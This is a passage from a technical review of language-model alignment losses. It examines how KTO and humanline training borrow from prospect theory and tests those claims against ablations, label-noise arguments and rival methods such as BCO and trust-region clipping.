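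The size of loss aversion also depends on the stakes and on how experimenters present the choice. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a public record of replications, covers 2022 work by Zeif and Yechiam. They reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion with its original procedure, but found none for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 participants that presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. Diminishing sensitivity has firmer support. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) found it on average across 812 estimates from 166 papers.

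These figures come from choices about money and products, and nobody has shown that they apply to reading text. Many of the labels used in alignment also don't come from people. For example, GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset Ethayarajh and colleagues used for their ablations. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had language models choose between gambles and sure amounts, and fitted loss-aversion coefficients between 0.88 and 1.59. When the models rated how each outcome would feel, one at a time, eight of nine chat models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. If ratings of text follow a similar pattern, a coefficient of 2.25 would describe model annotators badly.

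### From money to log-ratios

KTO keeps the outline of the value function and replaces each of its parts.

| Part | Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | an amount of money | the log-ratio, in nats |
| Curve | a power function with exponent 0.88 | a logistic function, with steepness β |
| Reference point | often current wealth | an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) |
| Loss aversion | λ = 2.25 for outcomes below the reference point | λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones, both 1 by default |

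Write u = s(x, y) − βz₀ for a response's score relative to the reference point. The loss is then

λ_D × (1 − σ(u)) for a desirable response

λ_U × σ(u) for an undesirable response

and training averages it over all the labelled responses.

KTO uses a log-ratio in place of the money that participants win or lose in experiments with gambles, although users never see this log-ratio. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify the substitution with the same reward formula that DPO starts from.

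KTO replaces the power curve with a logistic curve because the power curve's exponent made optimization numerically unstable. The power curve's slope grows without limit near the reference point, where every response lies at the start of training. The logistic curve is also concave for gains and convex for losses, but it flattens much more. Between 10 and 60 nats from the reference point, the slope of the power curve falls by 19%, while the slope of the logistic curve falls by about 99% at β = 0.1. Tversky and Kahneman did not measure anything like this saturation, which comes from the choice of a logistic curve.

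The reference point z₀ is in theory the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Sampling responses during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid the matched responses because these were selected as good or bad examples and so often have unusually large log-ratios. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, and compare the bias to people's tendency to overweight examples they have seen recently.

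The reference point z₀ sets the overall level of the scores, but a single number for a whole batch cannot cancel β log Z(x), which varies by prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that the reference point forces the policy to learn what makes a response desirable. If the policy raises the probability of a desirable response crudely, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve. Training treats z₀ as a constant, which weakens this argument because the gradient doesn't penalize the higher divergence. The reference point only determines which responses lie on the steep part of the curve.

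The two weights also differ from λ in when they apply. In prospect theory, λ applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas in KTO a desirable response has the weight λ_D even while its log-ratio is below z₀. The two schemes agree only once training has moved all desirable responses above the reference point and all undesirable ones below it.

In the running example, suppose users gave A and B a thumbs up and C and D a thumbs down, and z₀ is 1 nat. The push is σ(u) × σ(−u), with a plus sign if training raises the response's probability.

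| Response | Feedback | u | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up | −0.3 | 0.57 | +0.244 |
| B | up | 0.3 | 0.43 | +0.244 |
| C | down | −0.1 | 0.48 | −0.249 |
| D | down | −0.7 | 0.33 | −0.222 |

All four pushes are close to the maximum of 0.25. The logistic curve is almost straight within a few nats of the reference point, so KTO raises good responses and lowers bad ones by similar amounts. The curvature starts to matter when log-ratios reach tens of nats. A and B receive the same push because the labels don't show which of them is better.

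### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a larger family that they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. The name is an analogy with hardware-aware algorithms, which engineers design around the limits of a machine. Up to a constant, a loss in this family is a weighted average of

v(score of the response − average score of the reference responses)

where v is any function that never decreases, and the designer of the method chooses where the reference responses come from. DPO qualifies, with log σ as v and the rejected response as the only reference response. The clipped objective of PPO also qualifies.

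The definition of a human-aware loss requires a reference point but not loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, and a straight line is an acceptable value function. The hinge loss on the DPO margin would also count as human-aware, but IPO's squared loss would not, because it rises again once the margin exceeds its target.

DPO's implied value function is more loss-averse than KTO's. Log σ is 0.64 higher at a margin of 3 than at zero, and 2.36 lower at −3, so the loss counts 3.7 times as much as the gain. With default weights, KTO counts gains and losses of the same size equally.

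Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether being human-aware matters by comparing two human-aware losses with two others. The human-aware losses were DPO and an offline version of PPO, which trained on fixed data with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. The others were SLiC and conditional fine-tuning, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each training response and asks for a good one at test time. The researchers trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference datasets, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the fine-tuning targets.

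DPO and offline PPO did at least as well as the other two methods at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models reached a 50% win rate, and only when trained with a human-aware loss. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the four methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning. Offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest, which suggests a learned reward is less important than researchers had assumed.

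This is weak evidence for prospect theory. Unlike DPO, SLiC uses raw log-probabilities and a supervised term, and conditional fine-tuning never directly lowers the probability of a bad response. Either difference could explain the result without appealing to how people perceive gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the question difficult to answer because both groups contain very different methods.

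### KTO against DPO, with and without pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues then trained the same seven models with KTO on the same preference pairs, split into single examples. KTO and DPO performed about equally well after supervised fine-tuning. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the generally smaller Pythia models showed no significant difference. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO without supervised fine-tuning was competitive with KTO after it. DPO without supervised fine-tuning produced much longer answers, some of which continued with an invented conversation between the user and the assistant.

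KTO might still benefit from using examples that came from pairs. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's answers beat the fine-tuning targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals of about ±3.6 points overlap, so the result is stronger evidence that KTO can match DPO with much less data than that it outperforms DPO.

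In another test, they discarded desirable examples at random. Even with 90% of them gone, which left ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data. To make up for the imbalance, they set λ_D to 13.33 and left λ_U at 1, so desirable examples had four-thirds the total weight of undesirable ones.

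This follows their general advice to choose the weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × number of desirable examples) / (λ_U × number of undesirable examples) ≤ 3/2

Human loss aversion of about 2 would put the ratio of gain weight to loss weight near one-half. The recommended weights treat gains and losses equally or favour gains, presumably because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that tasks such as preventing toxic output may require weighting losses more heavily. They found that a ratio of 4:3 worked best on the three public datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

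### What the ablations remove

In the most informative experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of KTO at a time and trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, for one pass over UltraFeedback. They tested the resulting models on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some runs have no AlpacaEval result.

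| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, no reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| KTO, concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO, straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
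| KTO, λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | |
| KTO, λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | |
| KTO, λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | |
| KTO, λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | |

KTO leads DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K. A concave version of KTO, which replaces 1 − σ(u) with DPO's curve, −log σ(u), loses 11 of those points. The concave version also scores slightly below DPO on BBH and AlpacaEval 2. The two versions of KTO differ mainly in how they treat responses on the wrong side of the reference point. As a desirable response's log-ratio falls further below that point, its gradient shrinks under standard KTO but grows under the concave version. Nearly all of KTO's advantage over DPO in this table therefore depends on the curve flattening for losses.

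The reference point, the most characteristic idea in prospect theory, matters less. Fixing it at zero lowers KTO's score by 4 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, but KTO still scores well above DPO. The GSM8K drop may be partly chance. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, and with that sample each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

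Loss aversion makes the results worse. With λ_D = 0.5 and λ_U = 1, undesirable examples weigh twice as much as desirable ones, a ratio close to the human average that Brown and colleagues report. The BBH score falls from 52.6 to 30.5, far below the starting model. Equal weights do best on both tests, so favouring gains doesn't help either.

The straight-line version had the worst BBH score of all, and Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as support for the curved value function. Yet a straight line is much closer than the logistic curve to the power function that Tversky and Kahneman measured. The collapse more likely happened because training can lower the log-probability of an undesirable response without limit, and with a straight line each further nat reduces the loss by the same amount.

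On TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, however, KTO scored 31.2, lower than both DPO (36.5) and the concave version (36.6).

The comparison also depends on the learning rate, which affected the results more than any other setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best rate for KTO is usually two to ten times DPO's. For models with 8 billion parameters, they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, ten times DPO's usual default. But unless they said otherwise, they used DPO's default rate for all methods in their experiments to keep the results comparable with earlier work. This probably put KTO at a disadvantage against DPO, which makes its lead more impressive.

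The ablations used the same learning rate for every version, which makes the cause of each difference harder to identify. The concave curve is twice as steep as the logistic one at the reference point, and the ratio is far greater for badly placed responses, so the best learning rate probably differs between versions. If the concave version works best at a low rate, as DPO does, then the shared rate suited it and the true effect of the curve is larger than 11 points. If it needs an even lower rate than DPO, the effect is smaller. Tuning the rate separately for each version would show the curve's true effect.

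### Bad labels as a rival explanation

Flattening the curve for losses protects training from wrong labels, a benefit that doesn't depend on human psychology. Suppose a user mistakenly marked a response as desirable, and the policy now gives it a far lower probability than the reference model does, with a log-ratio of −60. With a reference point of 1 nat and β = 0.1, u is −6.1 and KTO gives the example a weight of about 0.002, which practically removes it from training. DPO gives a pair with a margin of −6.1 a weight of about 0.998, so the pair would be among the most heavily weighted in the batch.

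Ethayarajh and colleagues state this as a proposition. The example's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as u goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of its log-probability remains bounded. They suggest that this may be useful, because an example that remains so hard to learn may be mislabelled. They also warn that KTO may ignore difficult examples that are correct and so underfit. They expect DPO to do better when labels contain little noise.

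A short calculation makes the case for noise robustness stronger. With both weights at 1, the loss for a thumbs up and the loss for a thumbs down add up to exactly 1 for every u. If annotators flip a share ε of the labels at random, the expected loss on an example is

(1 − ε) × loss + ε × (1 − loss) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × loss

For any ε below one-half, this is minimized at the same point as the loss on correct labels. The logarithmic loss lacks this property because its values under the two possible labels add up to a number that grows with the distance from zero, so each wrong label pulls the optimum back toward zero. The result applies only to random errors, not to consistent biases such as annotators preferring longer answers.

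Unequal weights break the symmetry. With λ_D = 0.5 and λ_U = 1, truly undesirable responses have twice the net weight of desirable ones if all the labels are correct, but 3.5 times if 20% are wrong. Label noise in UltraFeedback may therefore have contributed to the loss-averse version's low BBH score.

A theorem about contradictory preferences makes a related point. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers y_a to y_b, with p above one-half, and the rest prefer y_b. If p^(1/β) × π_ref(y_a|x) is smaller than (1 − p)^(1/β) × π_ref(y_b|x), the optimal DPO policy still gives y_b the higher probability. KTO with equal weights increases the probability of y_a relative to y_b. (The proof assumes that the prompt has no other possible responses.)

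In the running example, the reference model is about 8,100 times as likely to write B as A. If 60% of annotators prefer A, DPO at β = 0.1 raises A's relative probability by a factor of (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, so the policy remains about 140 times as likely to write B. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since it is the original objective's intended compromise between reward and distance from the reference model. KTO makes no such compromise for a pair considered alone. The votes against A only slow the increase in A's relative probability, so a 51% majority eventually has the same effect as a 99% majority, unless training stops first.

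The theorem also requires gains and losses to have equal weight. If losses weigh twice as much, KTO raises a response's probability only when more than two-thirds of its labels are positive. If A has 60% support, KTO would lower the probability of A as well as B.

The noise explanation is plausible but untested, because Ethayarajh and colleagues did not vary the share of wrong labels. Evidence from other losses is mixed. The Savage loss also levels off for badly ordered pairs, yet did no better than the other losses Tang and colleagues tested. The explanation also requires many training examples to reach the flat part of the curve, which at β = 0.1 begins some tens of nats from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that scores under KTO tend to be much smaller than under DPO. One could test whether KTO filters out errors by recording the log-ratios during training and checking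 by hand the labels of the examples furthest on the wrong side.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

If KTO's results came from its value function, a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data without using prospect theory should do worse. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a method, BCO, which treats the score as the output of a classifier that predicts whether a response got a thumbs up. Sun and colleagues trained similar classifiers as reward models, but in BCO the policy itself supplies the score.

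The justification is an inequality. For any numbers a and b,

(1 + e⁻ᵃ)(1 + e⁻ᵇ) = 1 + e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ + e^(−a−b) > 1 + e^(−(a+b))

Taking logarithms, with a as the chosen response's score and b as minus the rejected response's score, gives

−log σ(s_chosen) − log σ(−s_rejected) > −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

The left side is the ordinary classification loss on the two responses taken separately, and the right side is the DPO loss on the pair. Lowering the classification loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. When A is chosen over B, the classification loss is 1.71 and the DPO loss is 1.04.

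The limit can be very loose. If training lowered both log-probabilities by 50 nats, the DPO loss would remain 1.04, but the classification loss would rise to 5.22. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a shift δ from every score. The best shift for one pair is the midpoint of its two scores, which brings the classification loss back to 1.71 in this example. Unpaired data has no such midpoint, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, which it updates gradually during training.

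BCO's shift plays the same role as KTO's reference point but needs no mismatched pairs and no theory of perception. Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's reference point obstructs training because it cannot go below zero to follow the average log-ratio over the reference model's responses, which has to fall as the policy learns. Their argument probably overstates the problem, since KTO with the reference point fixed at zero still did well in the ablation table.

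For a desirable response, KTO's push is σ(u) × σ(−u), while BCO's is σ(−u), with δ in place of βz₀. Jung and colleagues consider the extra factor σ(u) a defect because it makes training neglect desirable responses with low scores, while Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it a protection against noise. Apart from the reference point, BCO is the concave version of KTO that did much worse in the KTO ablation.

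Jung and colleagues tested both methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. On UltraFeedback and Capybara, two datasets of preference pairs, KTO beat supervised fine-tuning but generally did worse than DPO. BCO performed about as well as DPO, and better than the same classifier without the shift. On HelpSteer2, where annotators rate helpfulness on a five-point scale, Jung and colleagues turned the highest ratings into thumbs up and the rest into thumbs down. BCO beat DPO on all four models on this dataset, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

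In both papers, the logarithmic loss on single responses performs roughly like DPO. KTO performs well above that level in one paper and mostly below it in the other. Jung and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every method except for the number of training epochs, so an unsuitable learning rate may have lowered KTO's scores. Their results still show that single thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can be enough without a value function from prospect theory.

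In an earlier version of their paper, Jung and colleagues identified another problem with unpaired data, which also affects KTO. The responses that users rate thumbs up and thumbs down may come from different kinds of prompts. GPT-3.5's answers in UltraFeedback earned the top rating much less often on factual questions than in open-ended chats, so the good examples in training would be mostly chats and the bad ones mostly factual questions. To correct this, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone and used it to reweight the thumbs-down examples. On a 1.6-billion-parameter model, the shift raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 from 12.2% to 13.8%, and adding the reweighting raised it to 16.2%.

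### The case for prospect theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that successful losses work partly because they share biases with human judgment, and that the best loss depends on the setting. This is a more modest claim than the name of their method suggests. They don't claim that λ should be 2.25, and they note that the value function varies between people. Later descriptions are often less careful. In *SLIME*, for example, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) simply describe KTO as grounded in prospect theory.

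The KTO paper also argues that maximizing human value could differ from predicting preferences. Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt are equivalent for DPO, but according to the paper's theorem, they can produce different distributions of human value when the value function is logistic and the reference point is fixed. A method that fits preferences perfectly may therefore leave human value undetermined.

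The theorem depends mostly on its condition about the reference point. The reference point in the definition of a human-aware loss is an average of rewards, so adding 2 to every reward for a prompt would also add 2 to the reference point and leave the values unchanged. The theorem applies to people whose expectations stay the same when all the answers to a prompt get better. That may well be realistic over short periods, but the definition of a human-aware loss doesn't include this assumption.

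Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why KTO did better with human judges than with GPT-4. In 214 comparisons on OpenAssistant prompts, people preferred KTO's answer to the fine-tuning target 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. Individual human judgments agreed with GPT-4's only about two-thirds of the time, but the human comparison also left out questions that required special knowledge, such as coding, so either the judges or the prompts could account for the larger gap in the human results.

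The first substitution, from money to text, most needs evidence. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for text almost certainly differs from the one for monetary gambles, and they leave finding the right one to future work. To look for it, researchers could ask people to rate responses against a fixed reference response, fit a curve to the ratings, and train one policy with that curve and another with the logistic one.

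## Distorted probabilities: from prospect theory's weighting function to humanline training

KTO leaves out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that describes how likely an outcome seems to people. People tend to overweight extreme outcomes, such as a jackpot, and underweight typical ones. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses probability weighting to explain why online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses, usually works better than offline training on a fixed dataset. Other explanations, such as better coverage of possible responses, come from reinforcement learning theory.

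### The capacity function

In the version of prospect theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, people distort cumulative probabilities. For gains, this means the probability a of winning at least a certain amount, which the capacity function turns into a felt probability:

Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

There is no distortion at γ = 1, but for most people γ is below 1. Tversky and Kahneman's median for gains was 0.61, at which a 1% chance of the top prize is weighted as if it were 5.5%. A prize's weight is Ω(chance of winning at least this much) minus Ω(chance of winning more). A loss's weight is calculated the same way from the chance of losing at least this much and the chance of losing more, with a separate γ for losses.

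Liu and colleagues give the example of a gamble that pays $50 with probability 0.6 and $100 with probability 0.2, and otherwise loses $100. The chance of winning at least $50 is 0.8. If a player feels this as 0.8 but feels the 0.2 chance of $100 as 0.3, the $100 prize has a weight of 0.3 and the $50 prize has a weight of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. These felt probabilities are only illustrative, since the formula turns 0.2 into at most about 0.26 for any γ.

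| Prize | Probability | Weight in the example | Weight from the formula, γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| $100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.26 |

### Sampling what people perceive

As in KTO, the outcome is a response's log-ratio. Liu and colleagues argue that training should use responses drawn from the perceived distribution ω, because drawing them from another distribution Q misstates their utility to people. They bound the error by

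|utility under ω − utility under Q| ≤ max|v| × √(2 × KL(ω‖Q))

where v is the value function. The two utilities differ by the sum of (ω − Q) × v over all responses. This is at most max|v| times the total absolute difference between the distributions, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most √(2 × KL). If v stays between −1 and 1 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the error is at most 0.2.

Pinsker's inequality requires both distributions to add up to one, which prospect theory's weights generally don't do when a gamble has both gains and losses. The weights in the example add up to about 0.86 with Tversky and Kahneman's medians of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Rescaling the weights to add up to one would repair the proof.

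Liu and colleagues say they prove that online sampling approximates the perceived distribution better, but their bound doesn't compare online with offline data. To make that comparison, they assume that people perceive a distorted version of the current policy's distribution, with the same curve that describes how people distort probabilities in choices about money. Samples from the current policy then match the perceived distribution fairly well, while those from a weaker or stronger model have log-ratios that are too low or too high. The argument is reasonable if one grants the assumption, but the conclusion depends mostly on it.

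### Rejecting tokens

Nobody can sample from ω directly, so Liu and colleagues use rejection sampling, which draws from one distribution and discards some draws to imitate another. To imitate the policy with tokens from the reference model, the ordinary rule rejects a token when

π(token) / π_ref(token) < M × U

where M is an upper bound on the ratio and U is a random number between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues replace U with U^(1/γ), which follows a Beta(γ, 1) distribution, and use a correspondingly larger bound.

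The derivation assumes that the reference model wrote the response, that the capacity function has the standard form, and that responses with more extreme log-ratios have negligible total probability. Under the last condition, a response's weight is Ω(p), where p is its probability. For long responses, p is tiny, so Ω(p) is close to p^γ. Since p^γ is a product over tokens, the test can be applied to each token separately.

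The last condition can't hold for typical responses, since much of the probability lies on more extreme ones. Using p^γ everywhere overweights every response and so loses the underweighting of typical outcomes. The accepted tokens also follow a distribution proportional to π^γ × π_ref^(1−γ), not p^γ, because the rule draws its proposals from the reference model. If the policy and the reference model are identical, every token is equally likely to be accepted, and the rule returns the policy's distribution undistorted.

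For training, Liu and colleagues propose a two-sided version called humanline sampling. It also tests the inverse ratio, because an observer's impression may come from the current policy or an earlier one. Rejected tokens stay in the response to keep the text coherent, but they contribute no gradient to the policy.

### Clipping as a special case

PPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) already limit the same ratio. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage A, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With ρ as a token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under a recent version of the policy, each token contributes

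min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clipped term stops rewarding further change once ρ leaves the range. PPO's designers introduced clipping to stabilize training.

Liu and colleagues prove that the clipped term is a limiting case of humanline sampling. As both parameters of each Beta distribution grow without limit while its mean stays fixed, the random threshold becomes a constant, and humanline sampling accepts a token exactly when ρ lies between two chosen limits, which can be 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The theorem does not cover the unclipped term, which lets some tokens outside the range affect the gradient.

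This limit also removes the human parameter. The earlier derivation requires a Beta(γ, 1) distribution with γ at most 1. At γ = 0.61, this distribution has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so it is far from constant. The theorem therefore shows that a flexible family of rejection rules includes clipping, but not that clipping reproduces the distortion people show with money. If a token's log-ratio is its outcome, clipping seems to do the opposite in one respect, because it cuts off the gradient from the most extreme outcomes, which people overweight.

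### The humanline recipe

The practical method makes two changes to a loss that has a reference model, so it can't be applied to SimPO.

Humanline syncing copies the policy into the reference model every k steps, after computing the loss but before updating the policy. With k = 1, the reference model is always one step behind the policy. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that people's standards change as the model improves.

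Humanline clipping limits each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5, or a probability ratio between 0.22 and 4.48, before the loss is computed. In the running example, B has 25 tokens and a log-ratio of 4. If that log-ratio is spread evenly, each token contributes 0.16 nats and clipping has no effect. If a single token accounted for all 4 nats, clipping would reduce B's log-ratio to 1.5 and that token would receive no gradient. Liu and colleagues call the clipping asymmetric because the two limits may differ, but the limits they chose are symmetric in log-ratios.

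### Instruction following

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO, DPO and GRPO. The offline runs used 10,000 preference pairs from a dataset that Meng and colleagues had built from UltraFeedback prompts for their work on SimPO. For the online runs, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt, with fresh sampling every 32 steps, and the reward model ArmoRM selected the best and worst. Liu and colleagues chose this procedure because it closely matches how Meng and colleagues built the offline pairs, and they used about the same amount of training data for the offline and online runs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1.

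| Loss | Length correction | Offline | Offline + humanline | Online | Online + humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | yes | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| DPO | yes | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | yes | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |
| KTO | no | 14.1% | 14.7% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| DPO | no | 16.1% | 20.2% | 23.0% | 23.6% |
| GRPO | no | 12.6% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 21.6% |

With the length correction, online training performs 1.3 to 1.6 times as well as offline training, and humanline training closes the gap without new samples. Without the length correction, humanline training closes about 90% of the gap for GRPO, 60% for DPO and 10% for KTO. The humanline KTO model's answers were about 20% shorter than the online model's, which raises its corrected score.

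The main offline dataset was also close to the policy from the start, because its responses came from another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Offline training with humanline did about as well on responses from Gemma-2-9B, with corrected win rates of 22% to 26%. The source of the responses mattered more with a stronger policy, Gemma-2-27B. Humanline raised offline DPO's corrected win rate from 48.6% to 56.3% on Llama's responses and from 56.6% to 67.5% on Gemma-2-9B's. Online DPO reached 66.5%, which offline DPO matched only with both humanline and Gemma-2-9B's responses.

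Liu and colleagues therefore claim only that the method works with offline data whose responses are already fairly likely under the reference model before training. The quarter of the data with the lowest average log-probability per token, between −1.03 and −0.36, gave clearly worse results than the rest. An average of −0.36 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 70%, so most of the useful data was text the model could easily have generated itself.

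Offline GRPO with humanline took about twice as long as plain offline GRPO, but less than a sixth as long as online GRPO. The gap with online GRPO would have been smaller if the online runs had overlapped sampling with training.

### Mathematical reasoning

For math, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. They sampled responses once every 64 steps, drawing 64 times as many as they would when sampling at every step. This made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. Humanline GRPO matched the reward of fully online GRPO, which samples at every step, within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, both solved 59.3% of the MATH500 test problems, with a reported uncertainty of 1.9 points.

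These responses still came from recent versions of the policy, so this experiment tests whether training tolerates stale data rather than a fixed dataset. The reward also depends on whether an answer is correct, not on how likely it seems to a person. Liu and colleagues suggest that perceptual biases may still help because reasoning uses human language, but they offer no evidence for this.

The best syncing interval differed between the tasks. For instruction following, performance held steady for intervals up to k = 4 and then declined. In math, syncing at every step made the reward collapse, while intervals of 12 to 24 steps worked. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the smaller model. This makes sense if syncing affects training stability, but it is hard to see why people's standards should change more slowly when the model is smaller.

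### Could a trust region explain the gains?

A trust region limits how far an update can move the policy from a recent version. Syncing and clipping together have this effect, and would plausibly help for this reason alone. With a frozen reference model, DPO's gradient shrinks as log-ratios grow, and clipping relative to the starting model would eventually stop learning on many tokens. Regular syncing resets the log-ratios, so the policy can move a long way in small steps, while clipping stops updates on tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since the last sync.

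Syncing also makes the value function less important. At k = 1, the log-ratios reflect only the previous update, so DPO's margin should usually be near zero and its weight near one-half. Tang and colleagues showed that smooth losses behave alike when margins are near zero. The saturation that accounted for most of KTO's gains in its ablations should then rarely occur. Humanline DPO comes close to DPO without the weight σ(−m), a version that had produced degenerate text. Clipping and short training runs may prevent this in humanline DPO.

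Liu and colleagues ablated each change separately. Syncing gave most of the improvement, and without it the results were as poor as those from ordinary offline training. Clipping was still necessary to match online training, as both accounts predict.

They also compared humanline with an earlier trust-region method that copies the policy into the reference model after the update instead of before it. The earlier method did much worse, which they take as evidence that how the models are synced matters. But the comparison also changed the sync interval, from 1 step to a stated 1,024 steps. One pass through 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes only about 312 steps, so unless the runs were longer or "steps" means examples, the reference model was never updated. A fair test would use the same interval and clipping range for both methods and change only whether the copy comes before or after the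 update.

Other results give the perceptual account little support. Five clipping ranges had corrected win rates between 22.6% and 24.8%, with standard errors of about 1.3 points. Humanline sampling, which keeps the random thresholds, did no better than fixed clipping. Online training should show most clearly whether the distortion itself helps, because stale data is much less of a problem there. Adding humanline to it improved corrected win rates by only 0.3 to 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues expected a small gain because online data is already close to what people perceive, but the gain would also be small if humanline acted as a trust region, since there would be less to correct.

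Research on stale data in reinforcement learning has led to similar methods without a theory of perception. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that widening GRPO's clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restores strong early learning from stale responses. Humanline's upper limit of 4.48 is close to the wider range's limit of 5. The same paper traces later collapse to tokens in poorly rewarded responses, specifically tokens whose probability has already dropped sharply. Humanline's lower limit of 0.22 would block the gradient from many of these tokens, although the paper finds that the damaging updates occur in the text after them. *Prosperity before Collapse* (2025) also gets strong results by clipping fewer tokens, reducing the share clipped from 1.22% to 0.06% on very stale data.

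A closer comparison is SIS, the method in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), which also accepts or rejects individual tokens but targets the policy's actual distribution rather than a distorted one. SIS improved three algorithms, including GRPO, at every level of staleness tested on an 8-billion-parameter model. Correcting for stale data can therefore help without human distortion, although the experiment did not include humanline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives methods of this kind from two principles, regularizing updates and shaping the training data.

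Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of humanline or a detailed critique. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined online and humanline alignment. The *GLM-5* (2026) report describes clipping token ratios on both sides to control the bias from stale data. Using this kind of clipping in a large model suggests that it is practical, but isn't evidence that it works by imitating perception.

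### An experiment with people

Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive the probabilities of text, because they consider this intractable for very large output spaces. They acknowledge that their assumption about these perceptions is a limitation. Their experiments also had no human participants. ArmoRM labelled the instruction-following data, and GPT-4.1 judged the results.

Chatbot users may underweight rare outcomes rather than overweight them. Tversky and Kahneman told participants the probabilities, whereas chatbot users learn from the answers they see. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learned about gambles by sampling outcomes chose as if they underweighted rare events.

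Researchers could avoid the large output space by grouping responses into a few levels of quality. Participants would read many answers from one model and then choose between a fixed payment and a bonus that depends on the quality of its next answer. If the researchers measured the value of each bonus separately, they could use these choices to estimate a capacity function for text. They could then train three policies, one with that function, one with no distortion and one with the opposite distortion, keeping syncing and the share of rejected tokens the same. If new participants preferred the policy trained with the measured function, that would directly support the perceptual account. If all three did equally well, a trust region would be the simpler explanation.

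## Ranking responses correctly and generating good ones

In several experiments, policies became better at ordering responses but worse at writing them. A search engine only has to put results in the right order, but a language model also has to write its responses. Using losses borrowed from ranking to train a language model therefore relies on the assumption that a model that orders responses correctly will also write good ones.

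### Ranking accuracy

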